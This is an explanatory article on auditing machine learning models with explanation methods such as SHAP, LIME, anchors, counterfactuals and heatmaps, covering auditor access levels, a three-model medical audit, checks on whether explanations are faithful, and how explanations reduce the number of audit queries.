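# Auditing machine learning models with explanations, and testing the explanations themselves

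## Audits of models and the explanations auditors use

A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Lenders use such models to score applicants and hospitals use them to read scans, but the rules can consist of millions of numbers whose joint effect no person can follow. In an audit, a model's makers or outsiders examine it to establish whether it has a stated property, such as a bias against some group of people. Since the mid-2010s, auditors have had tools for this called explanation methods, or explainers. An explainer takes a model, and usually one input, and returns a readable account of the model's behaviour. Some researchers use explainers to audit models, while others test the explainers themselves, because a readable account of a model can still be wrong.

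### Who audits, and with what access

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) is a mathematical study of audits that use explanations. It divides an audit into four parts: a data scientist who keeps the model confidential, an auditor, the model, and the property being tested. The auditor submits an input, and the data scientist returns the model's decision and an explanation. The auditor then either submits another input or stops and answers yes or no. The property studied is whether the model is sensitive to a feature (one item of the input, such as income), meaning that changing that feature alone can alter the model's prediction. For example, an auditor might test whether a lending model is sensitive to the applicant's home zip code, which can stand in for race even when the data omit race.

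An audit's verdict depends on how the auditor states the property being tested. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had a higher rate of false alarms for black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard, calibration, which requires that a given score correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. A later check with auditing software supported both claims.

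An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, largely to check quality and compliance. Independent firms, standards bodies, researchers or civil society groups carry out external audits. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Yet most of the system-level audits covered in the literature review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) had no external, independent auditor.

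Auditors also differ in what they can access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for an input) and its gradients (the rates at which its output changes as its inputs or weights change). Grey-box access lies between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, including training data, source code and documentation.

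*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it gives direct evidence of how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues consider it too little because auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them, and explanations built from outputs alone are often unreliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise expects that higher levels of assurance will require access to internals such as weights and activations. In practice, more independent auditors tend to get less access. Vadlamani and colleagues list internal teams as typically having white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box access, and outside researchers and users only black-box access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025)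 describes unrestricted access to the necessary information as the professional norm for internal auditors.

### One applicant, five explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four features and lends to anyone with 50 points or more. The table gives the lender's rules, one applicant's details and the averages over all applicants. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Points | This applicant | Average applicant | SHAP contribution |
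|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 per £1,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | −20 |
| Debt | −3 per £1,000 | £10,000 | £8,000 | −6 |
| Years in current job | +2 per year | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Home in a listed district | −20 | yes | 25% of applicants | −15 |
| Total score | | 20 | 63 | −43 |

The applicant gets 60 − 30 + 10 − 20 = 20 points, so the lender refuses the loan. This model is simple enough to understand without an explainer, so a reader can check what each method returns against the model's rules. All five methods below give local explanations, which concern the model's output on one input. A global explanation describes the model as a whole.

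**SHAP** is a feature attribution method, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the players. The calculation starts from the average output, here 63, then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. The changes can depend on the order, so the method averages them over all possible orders, 24 for four features. If the model is a weighted sum and the features vary independently, each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Income, for instance, gets 2 × (30 − 40) = −20. The four contributions add up to −43, which is the applicant's output of 20 minus the average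 of 63. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values also give zero to absent features and never reduce a feature's credit when its effect on the model grows. The time needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, so practitioners use approximations.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**. It generates many variations on the input, obtains the model's output for each, gives more weight to variations close to the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. (The published method first recodes the input into yes-or-no components, such as whether a word is present; the example omits that step.) Around this applicant, the fit would return 2, −3, 2 and −20, which are the lender's own weights. LIME also limits the number of features to keep the explanation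 easy to understand. With a limit of two, and with income and debt each varied by the same few thousand pounds, it would probably keep only the district and debt, because £1,000 of debt moves the score more than £1,000 of income.

SHAP and LIME can differ sharply without either being wrong. If the lender stopped counting income above £60,000, LIME would give income a weight of about zero for an applicant earning £80,000, because earning a few thousand pounds more or less would not change the score. SHAP would attribute about 40 points to the same income, because the applicant gets 120 points for it and the average applicant gets about 80.

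Ribeiro and colleagues also show how explanations can help an auditor. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones, and it classified 94% of held-out test posts correctly. LIME's explanation put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class. A spurious feature is one that, like "Posting", correlates with the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it.

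**An anchor** is a region around the input, stated as a rule, within which the model almost always gives the same output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, add conditions to the rule one at a time until its precision reaches a set level (they used 95%). Precision is the share of inputs in the region that get the same output. For the refused applicant, the search might begin with "income at most £30,000", which gives a refusal in, say, 65% of cases. Adding "debt at least £10,000" might raise that to 88%, and adding "home in a listed district" to 98%, since only people with 20 years or more in their job could still get the loan. Each added condition shrinks the rule's coverage, the share of all applicants to whom it applies. One of their anchors, for a model that predicted which prisoners would be rearrested after release, included the conditions "male" and "black", and they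 concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail.

**A counterfactual explanation** is the closest input to the given one that the model classifies differently. For this applicant, it could be that the lender would have made the loan if their income had been £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) has an example with the same figures, and proposes such statements to inform people about automated decisions without disclosing the model. Paying off the whole £10,000 of debt would also get this applicant the loan. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs a pound of income against a pound of debt, and the paper suggests that several counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. Moving out of the listed district would not be enough, because it brings the score only to 40. An applicant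 told only about income would therefore learn nothing about the district rule.

**A decision path** is available only if the model is a decision tree, a branching series of tests. Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a tree. Among applicants with incomes below £35,000, the tree refuses those with more than £8,000 of debt. Among applicants with higher incomes, it refuses those from listed districts. It accepts everyone else. The path for this applicant is "income below £35,000, debt above £8,000, refused". This is the complete and correct reason for the refusal, but it doesn't show that the tree also refuses every higher-income applicant from a listed district.

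*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region that contains the input, paired with a simple classifier meant to match the model inside that region. This definition covers several of these methods. An anchor supplies a box and a constant answer. LIME implicitly supplies a small neighbourhood and a weighted sum. A decision path also fits, since the tree gives the same answer to every input that follows it. SHAP does not fit, because its scores come with no region in which someone could compare them with the model's other decisions.

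### Saliency maps

For an image, the features are pixels, and a feature attribution is a heatmap over them called a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed these maps from gradients. They took an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", calculated how fast the score would change with each pixel, and shaded each pixel by the size of that rate. Close to a given image, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, so the map serves the same purpose as LIME's weights in the loan example.

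*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, 14 by 14 cells in some networks, that record roughly where visual patterns, such as parts of objects, appear in the picture. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its cells, adds up the weighted grids, and discards negative values, which probably belong to other classes. The result is a coarse heatmap. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for "dog", while an earlier gradient method gave almost the same picture for both.

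In a small audit, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM heatmaps lay over faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses, which suggested that it was relying on gender. A count of the training images supported this without depending on Grad-CAM being right, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

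Gradient-based maps need white-box access to the model. LIME, anchors and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only its outputs, so outside auditors can run them on a model they can query.

### Is the property there, and is the explanation true?

An auditor who uses explanations has two separate questions to answer: whether the model has the property the auditor is checking for, and whether the explanation is true of the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of LIME, starts from the problem that people use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, though it "is not obvious" whether the explanations themselves deserve trust.

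The lender's scorecard is sensitive to the district, because an applicant with 60 points before the district deduction may or may not get the loan depending on their address. The lender computes the explanations, so it could send the refused applicant an altered attribution, with −35 for income, −6 for debt, −2 for years in the job and 0 for the district. This explanation would be false because it hides the model's sensitivity to the district. Checking the sum would not expose the false figures, since they still add up to −43.

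If the lender instead removes the district rule and reports that the district contributed zero, the explanation is true and the model lacks the property.

An auditor can also misjudge an honest lender. Suppose a model scores applicants only on income, at 2 points per £1,000, and people in listed districts earn £32,000 on average, against £40,000 overall. An applicant from a listed district earns £30,000 and so scores 60. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the model's expected output given the features revealed so far, and an address carries information about income. If the district is revealed first, the expected score falls from 80 to 64, and income then lowers it to 60. If income is revealed first, the score falls straight to 60 and the district adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −12 to income and −8 to the district, a feature the model never uses. Under the common shortcut of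 treating features as independent, the district gets zero. The −8 is correct by the definition, but an auditor who read it as a penalty on the district would wrongly fault the model.

Yadav and colleagues separate auditing the model from testing its explanations by assuming, in their main analysis, that the data scientist always returns true decisions and true explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg drop that assumption and prove that checking a provider's explanations from outside can take an impractical amount of data.

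### Two bodies of work, 2018 to 2022

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg set the two bodies of work side by side in their review of earlier research. Work on auditing, they write, often applies explanation methods to models "rather than the explanations themselves". They cite four examples:

- Yadav and colleagues' *XAudit*.
- Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, who interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations.
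- Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *ML4H Auditing*, who deal with models for health care.
- Poland (2022), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, who surveys open-source auditing tools, chiefly as aids to assessing fairness.

On the other side they place Leavitt and Morcos's *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) and a survey of quality metrics by Jianlong Zhou and colleagues (2021), which both call for more rigorous evaluation of explanation methods. The survey is easy to confuse with Yilun Zhou's experiment on feature attribution from the same year. They also mention a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola on the robustness of explanation methods, and a 2022 paper by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz on checking local explanations for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does.

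| Date | Auditing models | Testing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola |
| April 2019 | | *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* |
| September 2019 | Bhatt and colleagues | |
| Autumn 2020 | Oala and colleagues | Leavitt and Morcos |
| 2021 | | Jianlong Zhou and colleagues |
| 2022 | Yadav and colleagues; Poland | Dasgupta and colleagues |

Criticism of explanation tools developed alongside their use in audits, not after it. Tests of explanations were in circulation before Bhatt and colleagues posted their interviews. The health-care paper circulated as a meeting document of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU's *ML4H Auditing* (2020)) at the end of September 2020, a few weeks at most before Leavitt and Morcos. *XAudit* and Poland's survey both date from June 2022, after the two calls for rigour that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg contrast with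 them. Michal Moshkovitz worked on both problems, co-writing *XAudit*, which takes explanations as true, and the paper with Dasgupta and Frost, which sets out to check them.

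## Inspecting models with explanations in industry and medicine

Engineers and auditors use explanations mainly to catch faults that ordinary testing misses. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, and those examples tend to contain the same spurious features as the rest of the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, showed this with microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's more purple. They picked images so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. The network they trained was right on 99% of held-back images with the same imbalance, but it did little better than guessing, at 55.3%, on a test set with equal numbers of every combination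 of hospital and diagnosis.

Error rates for each combination would also have exposed this fault, but only if someone had recorded the hospital and suspected that it mattered. The best reason to use explanations in an audit is that they can point to features nobody thought to check, as LIME did with the word "Posting" and Grad-CAM with hairstyles. Yadav and colleagues give another reason, that true explanations can reduce the number of inputs an auditor has to submit.

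### Who uses explanations, and for what

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed two groups for their 2020 study. The first was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They mainly wanted help finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Those in finance also hoped to use explanations to judge whether a model was sound on individual cases, because regulation requires their firms to audit every deployed model internally.

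The study's findings on actual use come from the second group, about thirty people at about twenty organisations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average firm. Even in these organisations, the main users were the engineers and data scientists who built the models, and they used explanations far more to audit models before deployment than to inform the people affected. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation. One research scientist said that senior managers had pushed for explainability, and in some organisations it had become a formality.

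The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could leak information about the model or its training data. Explanations also often conflicted with what subject experts believed, so some organisations had an expert check each one before a user saw it.

One firm in the study, "Organization A", explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then run stress tests, and decision-makers such as loan officers check the model's outputs. Finally, Organization A computes Shapley values, and the risk analysts review them before launch to check that the model "uses the same features that a human would for the same task". In the lender's scorecard example, an analyst would see the −15 for a home in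 a listed district during this review and ask why the district counted at all.

"Organization B" detects drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps to see which part of the picture a model relied on. On small datasets, this simple method worked. The engineers could see why the model had reported a smile where there was none, and they found a fault in a detector for raised cheeks, which relied on the mouth because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

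The firm could not extend the method to its full collection of 100 million frames, because viewing one heatmap per second without a break would take more than three years. Averaging the heatmaps would not help, since a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. An average attribution is meaningful for a feature like a loan applicant's income, which is the same column for every applicant. The firm considered grouping similar heatmaps and labelling each group, but people would still have had to label the groups by hand.

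### Experts' intuition as the answer key

According to Bhatt and colleagues, organisations generally treated the judgment of experts as "the implicit ground truth for explanations". They took an explanation that matched an expert's expectations as a good sign about the model, and investigated when it didn't match. This is a reasonable way to find possible faults in a model, as Organization B did with its cheek detector, but a poor way to establish whether an explanation is true.

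Suppose a risk analyst expects a lending model to rely on income and debt, and approves it when the explanation lists those two features. If the explainer has missed a rule about the applicant's district, the analyst has approved a faulty model, and nothing in the review will reveal the mistake. If the explanation does list the district, the model may use it, or the explainer may have listed a feature that the model ignores, as in the earlier income-only example. The analyst cannot tell which by intuition, and may also distrust a good model because it has found a real pattern that the experts did not know about.

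Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how right it looks to people, from its faithfulness to the model. Organization A's experience shows how a firm can end up selecting for plausibility. It compared explainers, found that LIME gave results that did not fit human intuition, and used Shapley values. LIME's random sampling can also produce different explanations of the same decision, which is a separate reason to be wary of it. But a surprising result is not in itself evidence against an explainer. Audits exist partly to find models that do not work as experts expect, and a firm that chooses the explainer with the fewest surprises may discard the one that would have exposed such a model.

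The organisations' formal criteria did not always make up for this. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments and the criterion each organisation used to evaluate its explanations. In the three where loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators received the explanations, the criterion was completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the output they are meant to explain. The false attribution that hid the lender's district rule would pass that test. Faithfulness was the criterion for only one of the eight, a smile detector.

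### Clustering heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presented a method much like the one Organization B had considered. The paper used the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answers by relying on spurious features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

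Their heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the network's output.

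The researchers first examined individual heatmaps. They had trained an older type of image classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and it recognised horses well. But its heatmaps for horses concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The heatmaps for a neural network trained on the same task concentrated on the horse and rider instead. To test whether the older classifier relied on the tag, the researchers removed it from horse pictures, which greatly weakened that classifier's decision but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These tests measured the tag's effect directly, so they did not depend on the heatmaps being right or on anyone's view of which parts of a picture a horse classifier ought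 to use.

To examine a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes the statistics more manageable.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering. This method treats each heatmap as a point in a network and links similar ones. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. The method then computes a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the pattern of links.
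4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates that the groups are well separated. If the heatmaps fell into four unconnected groups, for example, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger.

A person then looks at a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps. The older classifier's horse pictures formed four clusters. One centred on horses and riders, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, with upright and wide pictures in separate clusters. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this result mainly showed that the method could find a known fault.

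The method also exposed a fault in the neural network that had seemed sound on horse images. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, from the sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They confirmed the finding by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

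*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to larger datasets by plotting the results in two dimensions so that people could look for clusters. In 2026, Delzer and Bender retested the method on nine versions of five image datasets, each with one known spurious feature. They tried to work out from clustered heatmaps which images contained the feature. In most versions, the smallest group, in which the feature and the label did not go together as usual, made up only 1% of the images, or 8 of the 800 used for training. Delzer and Bender tried different layers of the network and several clustering algorithms, and also sorted clusters by hand, but obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The failures included the tissue classifier that had scored 99%.

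Delzer and Bender needed a correct label for nearly every image because they wanted to use the labels to repair the models. An auditor's task is easier, since it only requires noticing that a suspicious cluster exists. But Delzer and Bender had the advantage of knowing what the spurious feature was, which auditors don't. Some of their successes took so much tuning that they doubted whether someone without this knowledge could have repeated them.

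### An audit of three medical models

The audit described in *ML4H Auditing* put the clustering idea to use in 2020. The ITU and the World Health Organization had set up a focus group on AI for health, which wrote guidelines for assessing medical models. A team of test engineers tried the guidelines on three models whose developers were able to share them along with test data. The procedure had four steps:

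1. The developers sent the model and data.
2. The engineers studied both, with the help of a questionnaire that the developers filled in. It covered matters such as the model's intended use, its data, legal and ethical questions, and known limitations.
3. The engineers ran three kinds of test, on error rates, explanations and corrupted inputs.
4. They recorded the results in a standard report.

The engineers checked error rates with Aequitas, a free auditing program that flags any of a patient group's error rates that is less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the largest group's. They paid most attention to missed cases. For the corruption tests, they added noise, blur and similar disturbances to the inputs at three strengths and measured how many more errors the model made.

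For the explanations, they followed the approach of Lapuschkin and colleagues but used a different clustering algorithm. They first separated the results into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. They then clustered the results within each group and examined representative ones with the model's owners.

**Diabetic retinopathy** is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A company based in the United States and India trained a neural network to detect it in photographs of the eye, and the network classified 89.5% of 848 test images correctly. To explain its decisions, engineers searched for masks that covered as little of a photograph as possible while changing the model's output as much as possible. The masks were too noisy to cluster usefully, and SHAP and saliency maps were noisy too. The engineers took this as a sign that the model was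 not focusing on relevant parts of the eye, such as arteries, and advised the model's owner to investigate.

That conclusion depends on the explanation methods working for this model, which the audit did not test. Other researchers had already raised doubts about saliency maps. The masks were also coarse, a 15 by 15 grid stretched over the whole photograph, while early signs of retinopathy can be tiny spots. The audit offers no way to tell whether the noise came from the model or the methods.

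The Alzheimer's model, from a group of neuroscientists in Switzerland, used the volumes of brain regions together with age and gender. The engineers retrained it to keep 196 people aside for testing, and it classified 80.6% of them correctly. They computed SHAP values for all 196 and used clustering to reduce these to 40 for people to review. They also computed an anchor for each of the 40. Every anchor included the size of the left or right entorhinal area, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early, and none included age or gender.

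The corruption tests support the anchors. Adding random noise to people's ages barely changed the error rate, and switching everyone's gender caused only four more errors. Adding heavy noise to the brain volumes made the model no better than guessing. Together, the two methods give stronger evidence than the anchors alone, because they agree despite having different weaknesses.

**The leukaemia model** sorted images of single white blood cells into 15 types. A team in Munich had trained it on 18,365 images from 200 people, half of them leukaemia patients. The engineers could use only Grad-CAM, because newer explanation tools did not support the old software version the model ran on. They selected 364 representative images. In the two misclassified examples they published, the heatmaps covered the nucleus and body of the white blood cell but not the red blood cells around it.

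For this model, the engineers clustered the images by output score rather than by heatmap. This gives up the main advantage of the original method. Lapuschkin and colleagues had stressed that clustering heatmaps can separate images that a model classifies identically for different reasons. If the leukaemia model had recognised some cells by their shape and others by a stain on the slide, but given both the same scores, the two kinds could have ended up in one cluster. The 364 images therefore represent the range of the model's scores, but may not represent all the reasons behind them.

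### What the explanations added

The table sorts the audit's main findings by the part of the procedure that produced them.

| Part of the audit | Retinopathy | Alzheimer's | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, documents and data | Meant for early detection, but its two classes cannot single out early disease; unclear where patients were examined | Meant for clinical diagnosis, but developers had left out 1,472 of 2,254 people, including those with mild impairment; no separate test set | Images from a single laboratory; no test on outside data |
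| Error rates by group | Missed 17% of cases in people aged 70 or over, against 8% at ages 50–59 | Missed 31% of cases from one research dataset, against 15% from the other | No patient details, so no analysis |
| Corruption tests | Many more errors with noise or altered contrast | Many more errors with noise on brain volumes | Mostly stable; some corruptions raised confidence in wrong answers |
| Explanations | Masks too noisy to interpret | Age appeared to push people in their fifties towards a diagnosis | No fault found |

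The most serious findings came from reading the documents and comparing them with the data. Two of the three models could not do the job their owners had described. The retinopathy model was meant to catch the disease early, yet its developers had counted mild cases as "no retinopathy" in training. The Alzheimer's model could separate healthy people from people with the disease, but doctors also see patients who fall between the two. The developers had left these patients out without mentioning it in the questionnaire. Explanations could not have revealed either problem, because they describe how a model separates its classes, not whether those are the right classes.

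The explanations suggested only one specific fault, which was in how the Alzheimer's model used age. For people aged 50 to 59, SHAP showed age raising the predicted chance of disease, and the engineers proposed a constraint on how the model could use age. The evidence was weak because the test set contained only seven people in that age group. The error rates published for them correspond to two missed cases out of four and no false alarms, so if age was wrongly raising their predicted risk, it did not cause any false alarms in the test.

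The anchors, backed by the corruption tests, provided some reassurance by showing that the Alzheimer's model relied on a medically sensible part of the brain. The leukaemia heatmaps were less reassuring because nobody tested them by altering the background of the images.

The models' owners said that heatmaps could help detect unwanted behaviour but explained a model's mistakes only to a limited extent. Noisy heatmaps made it hard for them to identify any systematic error, and the paper suggests interactive tools for exploring a model's behaviour. The owners were more positive about the questionnaire, which took them half an hour to two hours. They said it helped them review their own work critically.

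Three models are too few to show how much explanations generally add to an audit. No one knows whether these models relied on spurious features that better explanations would have exposed. In this audit, explanations could not replace the other parts, and several results from the explanations needed a further test before anyone could act on them.

### Tools and audit procedures since 2020

Poland's 2022 survey describes fifteen free tools and methods that auditors can use, including LIME and anchors, and links to the code. Poland calls explanations produced after training "viable model auditing tools", but adds that they are sometimes unreliable and that models simple enough to understand directly avoid this problem. Poland also notes that anchors, unlike LIME, make clear how far from the given input an explanation still holds. Poland had used several of the tools and found them reliable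 for detecting bias, but the survey does not test them. A free tool may also not run on the model being audited, as the leukaemia audit showed.

*A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods* (Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal, 2022) includes tests of the explainer in the audit. Multilevel models are statistical models used in insurance, among other fields, and the equation of the type audited here shows how much each feature contributes. An auditor can therefore compare SHAP and LIME with the model's own figures instead of an expert's expectations. The framework checks whether the explainer ranks the features correctly, how much of the model's output it leaves unexplained, and how often it mistakes a feature that raises the output for one that lowers it. It rates each result red, amber or green. For instance, an explainer is rated red if it gets the direction wrong more than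 20% of the time.

The researchers tried the framework on a model that predicted large insurance claims from 1,338 records. Both SHAP and LIME got the order and size of the contributions wrong, and sometimes the direction. Some of the disagreement may arise because SHAP and LIME measure different things. Age and body mass index were also strongly correlated in this dataset, which makes it hard to divide credit between them. Even so, an auditor who read these explanations as a description of the model's equation would have been misled. Auditors cannot run the same check on a neural network, because it has no simple equation to compare with the explanations.

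In *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Volkswagen and several German institutions give explanation tools a smaller role. They adapted a standard procedure for auditing information systems, with phases for planning, collecting evidence and reporting. They describe explanation software as a complement to this procedure, because each tool deals with one concern and a model can go wrong at any point from the choice of its purpose to its deployment. They also distinguish information that a developer discloses, which auditors have to trust, from experiments that auditors run themselves and can use to check the disclosures. By this distinction, SHAP values in a developer's report are a disclosure, while SHAP values that an auditor computes from the model's outputs are the result of an experiment.

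Delzer and Bender also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method Bender helped to develop, which uses experts without asking them how a model ought to work. Software alters an image until the model changes its answer, and an expert then says what the altered image shows. Suppose a model changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", but the expert sees the same unsmiling face with a darker watermark in the corner. The model must have relied on the watermark. The developers then add the altered image to the training data with the correct label and retrain part of the model. The expert only has to recognise a smile, because the model's change of answer provides the evidence about what it relies on.

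This method gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine dataset versions. It raised the accuracy of the two-hospital tissue classifier from 55.3% to 78.7% without anyone having to record which hospital an image came from. It did not help on a second version of the tissue data, which had a less even imbalance. A classifier trained on balanced data took the place of the expert throughout, so the results do not show how well doctors would do with thousands of altered images.

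## How explanations can reduce the questions an auditor must ask

In the medical audit, the engineers could run the developers' models as often as they liked. An outside auditor usually has to send each input to the company that holds the model. The company may charge for answers or limit their number, partly because anyone who collects enough of them can copy the model. Yadav and colleagues studied how much explanations can reduce an audit's query complexity, the number of inputs an auditor must submit to reach a verdict with a stated guarantee. The reduction depends heavily on the kind of explanation. One counterfactual can be enough to reach a verdict, while an anchor may give the auditor no information beyond the model's answer.

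### What counts as a successful audit

The auditor and the data scientist who holds the model agree on an explanation method before the audit begins. The auditor knows what kind of model it is, such as a linear classifier or a decision tree, but not its weights or branches. The model has a score between 0 and 1 for the property under audit, where 0 means it lacks the property altogether.

The property has to be testable, which means that any two models with the same output on every input must have the same score for that property. Sensitivity to a feature is testable because it depends only on outputs. An auditor cannot use queries to test whether a company deleted a customer's records before training, because training with and without those records could produce models that behave identically.

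Yadav and colleagues score a model's sensitivity to a feature using pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. A pair is responsive if the model's predictions for the two inputs differ, and the score is the share of all pairs that are responsive. In the lender's scorecard, two applicants who differ only in whether they live in a listed district form a responsive pair if the one outside the district has at least 50 points but fewer than 70, because the 20-point deduction then turns an acceptance into a refusal.

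An (ε, δ)-auditor is a procedure that meets two conditions for every model of the known kind:

- If the score is above ε, it answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the score is 0, it always answers no.

ε is the smallest sensitivity score the auditor commits to detecting, and δ is the accepted risk of missing it. There is no guarantee for scores between 0 and ε, because no practical number of queries would let the auditor distinguish a model that responds on one pair in a billion from one that never responds.

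### Testing random pairs

The simplest auditor uses no explanations. It submits random pairs, answers yes as soon as one is responsive, and answers no if none has responded after a fixed number. It never accuses a model falsely, because a responsive pair is itself proof of sensitivity. It can miss a sensitive model only if every pair it draws happens to be unresponsive. When more than a share ε of pairs is responsive, the chance of this over n pairs is below (1 − ε)^n, so the auditor needs

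(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 299 pairs, or 598 inputs. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the number to almost 3,000 pairs. The number of pairs grows in proportion to (1/ε) × log(1/δ).

This procedure works on any model, even if the auditor doesn't know what kind it is. Explanations are worth requesting for this purpose only if they let the auditor ask fewer questions than the procedure requires.

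### One counterfactual for a linear model

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and decides by the sign of the total: h(x) = sign(w·x + b). The lender's scorecard is an example. A feature is sensitive exactly when its weight is not zero.

The inputs with a total of zero form a flat boundary between the two answers. The shortest route from any point to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, and so is the list of weights w, read as a direction. The change from an input to its closest counterfactual is therefore a multiple of w. The nearest boundary point is

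x″ = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) × w,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The counterfactual lies a hair beyond it.

Suppose the hidden model has w = (2, 0, −1) and b = −1, and the auditor submits x = (0, 5, 0). Then w·x + b is −1 and ‖w‖² is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, so the nearest boundary point is (0, 5, 0) + 0.2 × (2, 0, −1) = (0.4, 5, −0.2). This point is on the boundary because 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = 0. The auditor sees only the two points, whose coordinates differ by 0.4, 0 and −0.2. The second coordinate has not changed, so feature 2 has zero weight and changing it can never alter a prediction, while features 1 and 3 have nonzero weights.

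A single query that returns a counterfactual settles the question for every feature, with no chance of error. A counterfactual contains a number for each feature, while a yes-or-no answer contains only one bit of information. With yes-or-no answers alone, the number of queries needed to learn a linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of features.

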